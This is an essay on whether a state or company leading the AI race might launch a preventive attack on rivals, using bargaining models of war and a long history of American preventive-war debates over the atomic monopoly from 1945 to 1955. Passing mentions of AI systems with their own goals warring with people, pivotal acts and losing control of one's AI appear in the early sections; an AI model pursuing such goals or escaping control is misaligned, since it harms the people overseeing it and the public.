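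Fearon also suggests that the rising state can resolve the commitment problem by giving up some of the sources of its future strength. In classical balance-of-power diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes allowed others compensating gains for this reason. An AI rival could hand over some of its advanced chips or let the leader's inspectors into its data centres. These concessions would be more credible than a promise of good behaviour because the rival couldn't simply take them back.

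But giving up chips weakens the rival in the next negotiation, and it may fear that the leader will then ask for more. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, because it did not trust him to stop there. The Soviet Union attacked. According to Powell, Fearon later found that two states in this situation need not fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but may fight if one concession changes it abruptly. In Powell's version of the model, where war destroys part of the good, the change has to be fairly large. If war destroyed a fifth of the good, a concession would have to change the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Giving up 5% of one's chips would probably change the balance only slightly, but giving up the only data centre that can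 train a frontier model may change it much more.

### What the two sides cannot show each other

The leader in the worked example attacked by mistake because it overestimated *p*. Its rival might have wanted to correct the estimate, but as Fearon explains, governments often can't do this by talking. Each has private information about its strength and gains from appearing stronger than it is, so the other has little reason to believe its claims. A government that proves it has an advantage may also lose that advantage by revealing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought Japan was too weak to dare attack them. Japan's government would have accepted a compromise, but it could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

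This problem is unusually severe for cyberattacks. A leader that has found a flaw in its rival's computing centres can't demonstrate it without helping the rival repair it, and the rival can't prove that it has good backups without revealing where they are. Both may therefore enter a crisis with confident but incompatible estimates. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a war between people and AI systems with goals of their own, and he expects similar failures because AI capabilities are hard to measure. He adds that abilities may appear suddenly as developers add data and computing power, which also seems relevant to two governments trying to judge each other's systems. One of his proposals is to cap increases in AI capability, which would make future shifts in power smaller.

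An advantage to striking first can also make war more likely. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If attacking first improves a state's chances of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division is stable. If war costs each side a tenth of the value of what is at stake, the advantage would have to exceed 20 percentage points. Fearon doubts that this advantage alone often causes wars, since even in July 1914 leaders did not think in quite these terms. He thinks it narrows the range of workable bargains and so aggravates other disputes. A leader that negotiates also gives its rival the chance to strike first, which in Powell's terms is itself a shift in power.

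Better information would not always prevent a war. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight during 1939 because it grew more certain of Hitler's aims and concluded that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. An AI leader that learned more about its rival might likewise discover that the danger was real. But a leader with a small advantage is more likely to find that an attack would fail.

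Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long and ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it makes companies and governments careless. The model partly supports both views. A quick transition leaves less time for misjudgements, but it also makes the shift in power more abrupt, which makes promises harder to believe. Competitors also have strong reasons for secrecy, so a fast race would probably still be ambiguous.

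### Windows, real and imagined

Leaders considering a preventive attack often say that their window is closing. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued in *Causes of War* (1999) that such windows make war more likely. A state whose opportunity is fading may attack, and even if it doesn't, it has less time for diplomacy. He also thought that governments often see windows that aren't there, and that these false perceptions cause much of the risk of war.

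Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984) argues that states often let a military advantage pass, because their leaders decide on war more for political reasons than by comparing forces. Germany, for instance, had a much better chance against Russia in 1905, after Russia's defeat by Japan, than in 1914, but it did not attack. The United States also did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when some Americans urged a preventive war.

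Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own. They can both be right if wars usually have several causes. Most great wars could then involve a preventive motive even though most states with such a motive stay at peace. An AI leader needs to know how often states attack when their window to do so is closing, and a list of wars can't show this because it omits the cases in which they didn't attack.

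An AI leader would find it unusually hard to tell when its window for acting was closing. Published estimates of the American lead changed greatly within a few weeks in late 2026, and a leader that relied on the wrong estimate might have rushed to use an advantage that was in fact growing. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's AI progress that would be reliable enough to justify a war. Part of the difficulty is that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

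His point should make a careful leader hesitate, but the same uncertainty can push an anxious one to strike. If the leader knew that its chances would stay at *p* for another six months, it would do better to spend most of that time collecting concessions and decide at the end. But a leader that doesn't know when its chances will fall might wait too long by delaying even a month.

Leaders who are most convinced that they have only a brief opportunity to act may also be the most inclined to skip the reviews that could show they are wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of policy exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first recommended a more aggressive American response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. People may, however, be bolder in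 exercises than in office.

### Several possible attackers

The danger of such a mistake grows when several leaders are able to act. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose several people all want the best for everyone, any one of them can take some irreversible step alone, and each has a slightly inaccurate estimate of its value. If the most optimistic of them thinks the step is worthwhile, that person will take it, even if all the others correctly judge it harmful.

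Suppose five actors, none of them reckless, each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to attack. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten actors, it is about 65%.

A leader far ahead of everyone else would be the only actor able to carry out a pivotal act, but where leads are small, several companies have nearly the same abilities. In AISI's hacking tests, the strongest American models of early 2026 came from two competing companies. A narrow lead thus makes an attack less likely to succeed while giving more actors the opportunity to try it. Each of them may also worry that another will act first, which the simple calculation leaves out.

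The 41% figure holds only if the mistakes are independent, and in practice they probably wouldn't be. Companies in the same city read the same papers, hire from one another and may use similar AI systems for advice. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance of an attack would stay at 10%, however many companies there were. Real cases would lie between these extremes. But when every company makes the same mistake, nobody is left to point it out.

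Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that a person in this situation give weight to the judgement of the others who could have acted but did not. They describe several ways to do this, from discussing the matter to deferring to a common procedure. An AI leader could fairly object to consulting its competitors, since they want to win and have an obvious interest in opposing an attack on themselves, but it could still consult its own government, allies or independent researchers. If none of them agreed that an attack was necessary, the leader would have good reason to doubt its estimate.

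Conformity is also risky, because one hesitant partner could stop an attack that really was necessary, and failing to act could be as irreversible as acting by mistake once the opportunity had passed. The curse therefore doesn't rule out ever acting alone, but it does mean that a leader whose estimate is just above the threshold should treat the restraint of others as evidence. In the worked example, a leader that puts *p* at 0.60 should probably not attack if several well-informed observers put it below 0.5.

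### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash have made the most direct study of preventive attack in the AI race. They deliberately take a political rather than a technical view, asking what would follow if AI kept advancing rapidly towards AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their main variables in his newsletter, Import AI:

- the character of the expected shift in the balance of power
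- how effective the various preventive strategies would be
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable

These factors correspond fairly closely to the quantities in the inequality. The expected shift is *p* − *q*, the effectiveness of an attack largely determines *p* and how long a victory lasts, and the cost is *c*. The belief that conflict is inevitable has no symbol of its own, but it makes peace look worse, because a leader that expects to fight anyway gains nothing from concessions that only postpone the war.

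Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely, but they think the odds are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first mover to keep its advantage. A leader with a small lead may hold only some of these beliefs. It might expect rapid change but also expect its rivals to catch up. Being first would then have little lasting value unless it attacked, and an attack that only delayed its rivals would add little.

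The inequality may explain why *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers a state more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Before anyone has AGI, its effects are speculative, so a government that attacks must accept definite losses to avoid one that may never happen. A state that already has AGI knows more about what its rival is about to gain. It can also use the system in the attack, which raises *p*, while its rival can't yet use AGI to respond.

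A leader with a small lead can therefore still be in the more dangerous situation. A state that reaches AGI four months before its rival has a monopoly for those four months and knows the monopoly is about to end. It would have the strongest motive to strike that Burdette and Demelash identify, and very little time to check its estimates. Four months may not be enough for a successful attack, however.

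Delaney is more worried, partly because he considers a different case. He is mainly concerned with states that are behind and fear that the leader will soon dominate them, whereas Burdette and Demelash judge that a state is less likely to attack to prevent a monopoly. Delaney also reasons from what would be rational for a state that understood that superintelligence might end its independence, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that policymakers will see the danger so clearly. They think that people without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. But they expect the risk to rise sharply if one side could see that the other's leading systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

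If they are right, the low probability reported by Burdette and Demelash may hold only while most leaders remain unconvinced. Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, likewise argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. They can explain how powerful AI may become and so encourage the beliefs that make an attack more likely, or they can keep quiet and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. But silence has a drawback, as Rendall and colleagues point out, because a government that dismisses superintelligence may also underestimate the risk of losing control of its own.

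## Who urged preventive war on the Soviet Union, and why was it refused?

After 1945, American leaders expected the Soviet Union to end their atomic monopoly eventually. Some Americans, and at least one famous Englishman, thought the United States should use its advantage while it lasted. The American position then is the closest historical parallel to that of an AI leader that has a powerful technology first and knows a rival is catching up. The debate continued until 1954, and two presidents refused to attack.

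*War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) examines the question of preventive war from 1945 to 1955. Historians disagree about how common the idea was. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Wasting Asset*, which covers American worries about the nuclear balance from 1949 to 1954, argues that such thinking reached well beyond a few outspoken officers. The strategist Bernard Brodie, who lived through the debate, recalled preventive war as a live issue before 1950, but only among "a very small but earnest minority". Both can be right, because far more people feared losing the nuclear advantage than wanted to start a war over it.

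### Proposals and war plans, 1945 to 1948

In a memorandum of January 1946, Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime project to build the bomb, wrote that Americans appeared to be idealists. If they were truly realistic, he wrote, they would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any other country that tried. This is close to the pivotal act that some AI researchers imagine, since it targets a rival's programme to keep a monopoly.

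*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes the plans that the armed forces were meanwhile drawing up for a war with the Soviet Union. The war plans Pincher (1946), Broiler (1947) and Crankshaft (1948) all called for an early air offensive with atomic bombs against Soviet industry. Military studies of the time forecast that the Soviet government would avoid a major war for several years and that one would most likely begin through a Soviet miscalculation. The plans were contingency plans for what the forces would do if war came and didn't recommend starting one, so they alone are poor evidence that the Pentagon wanted a preventive war.

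Some officers did recommend preventive war, however. Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated one with atomic weapons in a secret memorandum of April 1948. Others wanted to change the law or national policy. After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, an evaluation board led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged the country to revise its traditional idea of aggression. The board argued that there was no good defence against atomic bombers, so the United States had to be ready to strike before an enemy could seriously damage it.

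The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that the president should consider this. They put brackets around the relevant paragraphs in the report they sent him and explained that such a change was a political decision for him to make. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, attached a letter about legislation that would define an "incipient attack" and make it the president's duty to order atomic retaliation to prevent one. Gentile thinks Forrestal chose the word "retaliation" to avoid fully endorsing preventive war.

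Much of this was preemption in the strict sense, since the enemy would be about to attack. But whether a strike was preemptive depended on what counted as an attack. Orvil Anderson, an air force general, had written in an official report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy commits an overt act of war simply by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. Destroying that force before the enemy could use it was therefore "defensive action and not aggression". Under this definition, a state can preempt an attack that is years away, so preemptive war is no longer distinct from preventive war.

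None of these proposals became policy.

### Did Bertrand Russell urge preventive war?

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell is a surprising figure in this debate, since he had gone to prison in 1918 for opposing the First World War. After 1945 he wanted a world government strong enough to prevent another war, and he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle.

Bertrand Russell's own statements are fairly strong evidence that he supported preventive war. In October 1945 he proposed a confederation that the Soviet Union would be invited to join. If it still refused after time to reflect, he wrote, the conditions for a justifiable war would be met, and "A casus belli would not be difficult to find." In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a powerful alliance could give Russia a choice between joining and war. In a private letter to Walter Marseille in May 1948, he wrote that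 communism had to be wiped out and added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He later denied supporting a preventive atomic war, but in a 1959 television interview he said that he had been prepared to fight if the Soviets had not given in.

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, defends Russell by distinguishing between urging war outright and urging it only if the other side rejects an ultimatum. He also considers whether the person making the second recommendation expects the ultimatum to work. Perkins finds that Russell never urged war outright and that, from 1945 to 1947, he publicly recommended an ultimatum he expected to succeed. In one speech, Russell called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. In September 1945 he had also considered the idea that America should make war on Russia within two years and establish a world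 empire. He thought only this could save the world, but wrote that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

Russell became less confident that the threat would work in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. In March he still recommended the threat but offered no opinion on whether it would work. According to Perkins, the letter to Marseille is the only place where Russell recommended an ultimatum and expected it to fail.

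Newspapers also reported that he had urged immediate war in a talk at Westminster School that November. He had said that war before Russia had the bomb would be better than war afterwards, and that submission was unthinkable. But he was answering a question about Britain's chances of surviving another war, and he made the choice conditional on continued Soviet aggression. In the talk itself, he had recommended strengthening the Western alliance until the Russians saw that they couldn't win a war. Within about a week he called the reports inaccurate.

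In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the philosopher David Blitz goes further, arguing that Russell proposed a conditional threat meant solely to prevent war. Russell had never been an absolute pacifist. He thought a few wars were necessary evils and had supported the war against Hitler. The failure of appeasement before that war led him to conclude that only firmness would work with Stalin. When the international situation changed in the 1950s, he looked instead to neutral countries to mediate between the superpowers.

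People could share Russell's goal of a world government without supporting his ultimatum. Blitz compares him with Albert Einstein, who shared that goal but did not threaten war. Einstein proposed inviting the Russians and, if they refused, going ahead without them while still aiming for their eventual membership.

Perkins and Blitz are right that Russell did not publicly call for a surprise attack, and critics who paraphrase him as wanting to drop bombs on Moscow are unfair. But he was serious about the threat. As he said in 1959, "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." If he had put the chance of Soviet acceptance at 80%, he would have been recommending a one-in-five risk of atomic war. The less likely acceptance became, the less his policy differed from preventive war, and by May 1948 he privately expected refusal. It seems fairest to say that he urged an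 ultimatum, usually hoping for peace but at least once expecting war. Anyone who wants an AI leader merely to threaten its rivals also has to say what happens if they refuse.

### The summer of 1950

Preventive war first became a public controversy after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950.

On 25 August 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, gave a speech at the 150th anniversary of the Boston naval shipyard. According to Pace's *What Are We Waiting For?*, Matthews praised the American revolutionaries as "aggressors for freedom" who had started a war against Britain in a holy cause. He thought the war in Korea presented his own generation with the same choice. He conceded that democracies did not normally seek peace by violence, but said they might have to if they wanted to survive. The United States should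 therefore be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

Matthews expected critics to call this imperialist aggression. In a passage quoted by the National Guardian (1950), a left-wing weekly, he said Americans could accept the slander with complacency because "we would become the first aggressors for peace". He spoke deliberately, according to TIME, but he was an Omaha lawyer, not a military strategist. His case was about moral courage, and he did not explain how the United States would win such a war.

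Anderson was far better qualified. He had been deputy commander of the Eighth Air Force in the Second World War and now led the Air War College, where he lectured officers for three or four hours at a time on the advantages of an atomic attack on Russia. A few days after Matthews's speech, a reporter from the Montgomery Advertiser asked him for his views on the record. TIME's *The Five Nests* quotes him as saying, "I don't advocate preventive war, I advocate the shedding of illusions." He argued that the two countries were already at war, and that civilization demanded that Americans act because Stalin kept announcing that he would destroy the United States. If ordered to, he said, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week," and he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization.

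Anderson, who had proposed destroying every Soviet atomic base, later admitted that he had picked the number five out of the air. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, suspended him and ordered an investigation, and the air force then put him in charge of a wing that trained aircraft mechanics. But Anderson had taught much the same doctrine to officers since 1947, and according to TIME, he had said publicly what many of them said privately. The suspension therefore shows that a general could not advocate preventive war in a newspaper, but it is weaker evidence about what the air force believed.

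John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and advised the US government on nuclear weapons, is often quoted as the most uncompromising advocate of preventive war. He is supposed to have said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The usual source is an article by the journalist Clay Blair in Life magazine in February 1957, a few weeks after von Neumann's death. Blair dated the remark to 1950 but did not say where von Neumann made it or who heard it. He also reported that von Neumann thought a world government was inevitable but impossible while Soviet communism ruled half the world. If so, his view was close to Russell's.

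The famous words attributed to von Neumann may well be authentic, but they rest on a single second-hand report that he could no longer correct. They are also a quip, with no explanation of how an attack would have succeeded. His general outlook is better documented, since he told a Senate committee in 1955 that he was more militaristic than most people.

Some ordinary Americans were enthusiastic. One man in New York sent Matthews the lyrics of a marching song he had written, "What Are We Waiting For". Pace finds that many supporters thought of atomic bombs as war-winning weapons and had little idea how many the country had or how it would deliver them. The letters suggest that some people favoured an attack partly because they overestimated their own side's strength, but letters to a politician who has just called for war can't show how common support for an attack was.

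### The argument the advocates shared

Matthews appealed to the American Revolution, Anderson to self-defence and Russell to world government. Their reasoning nevertheless had a common core, which can be set out in four steps:

1. The Soviet leaders are implacable and will attack or subjugate the West when they are strong enough, whatever it offers them.
2. The United States has an atomic advantage now and will lose it within a few years.
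3. Nobody can reliably stop atomic bombers, so a war fought after that will be far more destructive for the West.
4. It is therefore better to force the issue now, by attacking or by threatening to attack.

Much of the case for preventive war was reasonable. The Soviet Union did get the bomb, and *War Now?*, TIME's 1950 survey of the arguments, pointed out that having more bombs than its enemy would help a country little once the enemy had enough to wreck that country's industry. The argument also didn't require certainty that war would come. If a later war would be five times as bad as an immediate one, and an immediate war would prevent it, even a 25% chance of the later war would be a reason to fight now.

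But the estimates behind such a calculation were poor. General George Kenney (1950), whose command included Anderson's college, warned Vandenberg in April that the Soviet Union might have 1,200 long-range bombers even sooner than July 1952, the expected date. In the same letter he said the official figures for Soviet air strength in the Far East seemed much too high and that he didn't know where they came from.

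The advocates also relied more heavily on the claim that the Soviet leaders were implacable than the evidence justified. Anderson inferred it from threats to destroy the United States that he attributed to Stalin. But leaders who make such threats may still want to stay alive, and if they do, a strong defence can keep the peace with them for a long time. The advocates further assumed that an attack would end the Soviet threat. If they were wrong, the United States might have had to fight both the preventive war and the later war it was meant to prevent.

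### Truman's refusal

Harry Truman answered Matthews and Anderson on 1 September 1950 in a broadcast about Korea (text published by the Truman Library). "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war," he said, calling it "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries". He said the United States was arming only to defend itself, and he thought free peoples could discourage further Soviet aggression if they were strong and united.

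Truman had political reasons as well as this moral one. In the same speech, he told Americans that their soldiers were fighting in Korea to uphold the rule of law against aggression. He said that 53 of the 59 members of the United Nations had joined in meeting the challenge and that 30 had promised practical aid. He also tried to reassure the Chinese people that the United States wanted no wider war. His government could hardly make these statements while its navy secretary was calling for a war of aggression.

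Truman's moral conviction was probably sincere. He wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile distrusts the memoirs because he thinks Truman projected later ideas about deterrence onto a period when planners thought mainly about winning. But earlier evidence also supports his sincerity. *Containing the Atom* (Pauly, 2010) shows that Truman kept the decision to use atomic weapons for himself and put the bombs in civilian custody over the objections of military leaders. In January 1950, at the meeting that approved work on the hydrogen bomb, he privately told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that he had always believed the United States should never use "these weapons".

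Truman's record isn't entirely consistent. He had ordered the bombing of Hiroshima. In January 1952, exasperated by the Korean armistice talks, he sketched an ultimatum in his private notes that threatened the Soviet Union with all-out war and listed cities to be destroyed, but he never sent it.

### The reasons in NSC 68

The most careful official discussion of preventive war was written before Matthews spoke. In January 1950 Truman asked for a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb, and the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, under Paul Nitze, led the writing. The result was the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a secret paper that became famous for urging a huge increase in military spending. It considered four courses: continuing as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of the free world's strength.

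Nitze and his colleagues took the case for war seriously. Its supporters said that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the West and held back only out of expediency. Some added that democracies could mobilize properly only in an actual war. Nitze's group called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" but rejected it.

Their military reason was that an attack would not win. The United States could strike a powerful blow with atomic bombs, but it had little else to attack with, and they did not expect the bombs alone to make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet armies could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow and destroy the free institutions of Western Europe. TIME's survey came to a similar conclusion and added that American bombers could hardly find the atomic bombs that the Soviet Union had already made and hidden.

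NSC-68's moral reason for refusing was that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans. It predicted that the public would support the war once it had begun, but that many people would doubt that the war was just or that their government had honestly tried everything else.

From this they drew a political reason against attacking, which an AI leader might also consider. Even more people abroad would have such doubts, especially in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation, so it would be hard to build a satisfactory international order after the war. The United States could win the war and be hardly any closer to winning the ideological contest it was supposed to be about.

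The paper's one exception was that the United States could strike first in answer to a "blow which is on its way or about to be delivered", and it called for US forces to be alert enough to do so. The paper thus rejected preventive war but accepted preemption, a distinction that Anderson's definition of an attack had removed.

An essay republished by Bunk, a website about American history, argues that the dominant figures in Cold War foreign policy considered preventive war fundamentally un-American. The reasoning in NSC 68 partly supports this. But in 1950 the moral, military and political reasons all favoured restraint, so we can't tell from NSC 68 what the same officials would have done if they had expected a quick and easy victory. They were still willing to put pressure on the Soviet Union, and hoped that the military build-up would eventually force it to change its behaviour.

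### Eisenhower's doubts and his final answer

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and in August the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. For a time he was less certain than Truman had been about rejecting preventive war. In a memorandum of 8 September to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, he worried that an endless arms race would either drive the United States to war or turn it into some kind of dictatorship. In those circumstances, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

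Eisenhower was raising the question of war, not proposing one. His argument differed from Anderson's because it rested on the cost of permanent readiness, not on an inevitable Soviet attack. When his advisers revised national strategy that autumn, the State Department suggested a flat ban on aggressive actions involving force against Soviet bloc territory, and Eisenhower said he would prefer to leave that paragraph out. The final policy nevertheless replaced the aim of eliminating the Soviet threat with the aim of reducing it.

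Military advisers raised the idea of preventive war again in 1954. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed that the United States consider deliberately starting a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, objected that this went against every principle on which the nation was founded.

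Eisenhower's own objection was mainly about what would follow a victory, a political reason that holds even if the attack succeeds completely. In June 1954 he asked a gathering of senior officers to imagine that they had won. They would face a vast area from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without government or communications and full of starving people, and he asked what the civilized world would do about it. When a reporter asked him about preventive war in August, he replied that he could not imagine one today. "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said of a conflict that would leave several cities in ruins and thousands of people dead.

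By the end of 1954, Eisenhower's advisers had drafted a basic national security policy that rejected preventive war and acts intended to provoke war. He approved it in January 1955. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes more broadly that no American president who faced the actual prospect of nuclear war has believed dominance to be achievable or safe. But Eisenhower had seriously considered preventive war a year before he rejected it.

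A White House memorandum of 8 December 1954 records him as insisting that, as long as American forces stayed in Europe, the United States would remain free to use atomic weapons first if those forces were threatened.

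## Was the American atomic monopoly the opening its advocates saw?

Advocates of using the American atomic monopoly before it ended assumed that the United States had enough bombs to win, but many of them did not know how many it had. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him as saying that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, high-ranking military men and a few others knew.

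### Bombs, aircraft and assembly teams

The yearly totals are now public. In the table, the official figures for American bombs and their combined explosive power come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The higher estimates come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The Soviet figures are outside estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of an Indian disarmament coalition.

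| Year | US bombs, official | US explosive power, megatons | US bombs, higher estimate | Soviet bombs, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 640 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 1,005 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 1,436 | 120 |
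| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 | 2,063 | 150 |

The two American counts differ by a factor of more than two in 1947 and 1948. The official count is probably better, since it rests on the government's own records. But both counts are small for most of the monopoly, and according to the Department of Energy, the country built only four bombs in 1947.

The United States also could not quickly turn its stored bombs into an attack on Moscow. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that assembling one of the early bombs took 39 men more than two days. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that in 1946 the force had fewer than a dozen bomb cores and too few teams to assemble even that many bombs. When Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", according to someone in the room.

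The aircraft were scarce too. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, counts 22 B-29 bombers able to carry atomic weapons in 1947. The Strategic Air Command, which would have flown the missions, had half its proper manpower at the time. Rosenberg puts the number of bombers at about 30 through 1948, all in a single bomb group in New Mexico. The command had no bombs of its own, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept them and closely guarded the details. The B-29 also lacked the range to reach some targets and return, and air force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions.

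Even the officers who wrote the war plans didn't know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) reports that the first joint plan, in 1946, called for dropping 196 on 20 Soviet cities, when only nine existed. The planners for Broiler, the following year's plan, assumed at least 100 bombs, but Battle notes that the stock had barely reached 50 by June 1948.

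The air force also didn't know exactly where to drop the bombs. By 1947 it had a list of more than 5,000 possible targets, about 4,000 of them industrial sites in the Soviet Union, but Battle describes the crews' target folders as outdated and often wrong. Much of the information came from interviews with former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought Soviet forces. The United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

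American Diplomacy cites an estimate, made at the time, that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. If that was right, the United States did not have enough until 1951, two years after its monopoly ended.

### What the Harmon committee expected an attack to do

In October 1948 Secretary Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned air offensive would achieve. They gave the question to a committee of two officers from each of the three services, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, which reported in May 1949. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined Trojan, the war plan then in force. Bombers would attack 30 cities in the first two weeks and another 40 by about the thirtieth day. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the number of bombs as 133, with eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. That would have used up most of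 the stockpile, and there may have been fewer than 133 bombs at the time of the report.

The committee's main estimates were as follows:

- The Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40% of its industrial capacity, though not permanently.
- The loss would be heaviest in high-grade aviation fuel (70 to 95%), aircraft engines (65 to 80%) and oil refining (60 to 75%), and negligible in electric power.
- Up to 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be casualties, out of 28 million living in the 70 cities.

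These figures assume that every bomb reaches its target. The committee's instructions excluded the chances of delivery, which the Joint Chiefs were having others study. The 1946 plan had allowed for losing up to 35% of the bombers. The navy was more doubtful. Battle quotes its senior officer, Admiral Louis Denfeld, on the navy's "honest and sincere misgivings" about unescorted bombers flying deep into defended territory to find targets nobody had accurately located. Denfeld was competing with the air force for money, which gave him a motive to doubt the bombers, but the state of the target folders suggests that his doubts had some basis. Harmon and colleagues calculated that damage and deaths would fall roughly in proportion if fewer bombs arrived.

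The committee did not expect the attack to bring surrender by itself, destroy the roots of communism or critically weaken the leaders' hold on the people. It thought the attack would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreigners, and make them more willing to fight. A minority might turn against the regime, but too few to matter much unless Allied armies and propaganda quickly took advantage of the confusion. The Joint Chiefs considered these predictions informed opinion on a controversial subject, which is fair. But the Soviet Union had just won a war with Germany in which it lost about 27 million people, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths from the attack.

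The planners had reserved some bombs for the Soviet atomic programme, but the committee found that too little was known about the programme's sites to justify assigning any of these bombs to them. It also saw no evidence that the attacks on the 70 cities would destroy a significant part of the programme by accident. So a preventive war in May 1949 could have killed millions of people and left the Soviet bomb project largely untouched, three months before its first test.

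The report still described atomic weapons as the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and said that for national security the advantages of using them early in a war "would be transcending". It also called the precision of its figures unrealistic. Its estimate for industry as a whole was based on how much of the urban area the bombs would destroy, and assumed that factories stand where people live. The true loss could have been well above or below the estimated range.

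### Western Europe as the hostage

In 1948 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, but its army was within reach of Paris. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American planners working on the 1946 war plan Pincher counted 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellites against 17 Western ones. They expected the Red Army to overrun most of the continent, and hoped to hold on in Italy or Spain. Under Halfmoon, the 1948 plan that led to Trojan, Western troops would retreat to the Rhine, resist as best they could and then evacuate through French and Italian ports. The Americans would eventually have to invade to retake the continent.

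Bombing would not have prevented this. Harmon and colleagues judged that it would not seriously impair the Soviet advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. After that, Soviet forces would run short of fuel and then of aircraft and other equipment, but nobody could tell when, because it depended on how much they had in store. The committee also expected the Soviet Union to retaliate in every way it could, including with any weapons of mass destruction it had. (The Joint Chiefs thought it would use those anyway.)

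These plans are limited evidence about preventive war because they assumed that the Soviet Union had started the fighting. Under Trojan, the first atomic raid came on the ninth day. A surprise attack might have caught Soviet air defences unprepared and the Soviet army scattered. But most of the bombers would have had to fly from Britain, Egypt or Okinawa, and crews and equipment would first have had to get there, which the Soviet Union might have noticed. The British government would presumably have wanted a say too, since Britain was the nearest target for retaliation.

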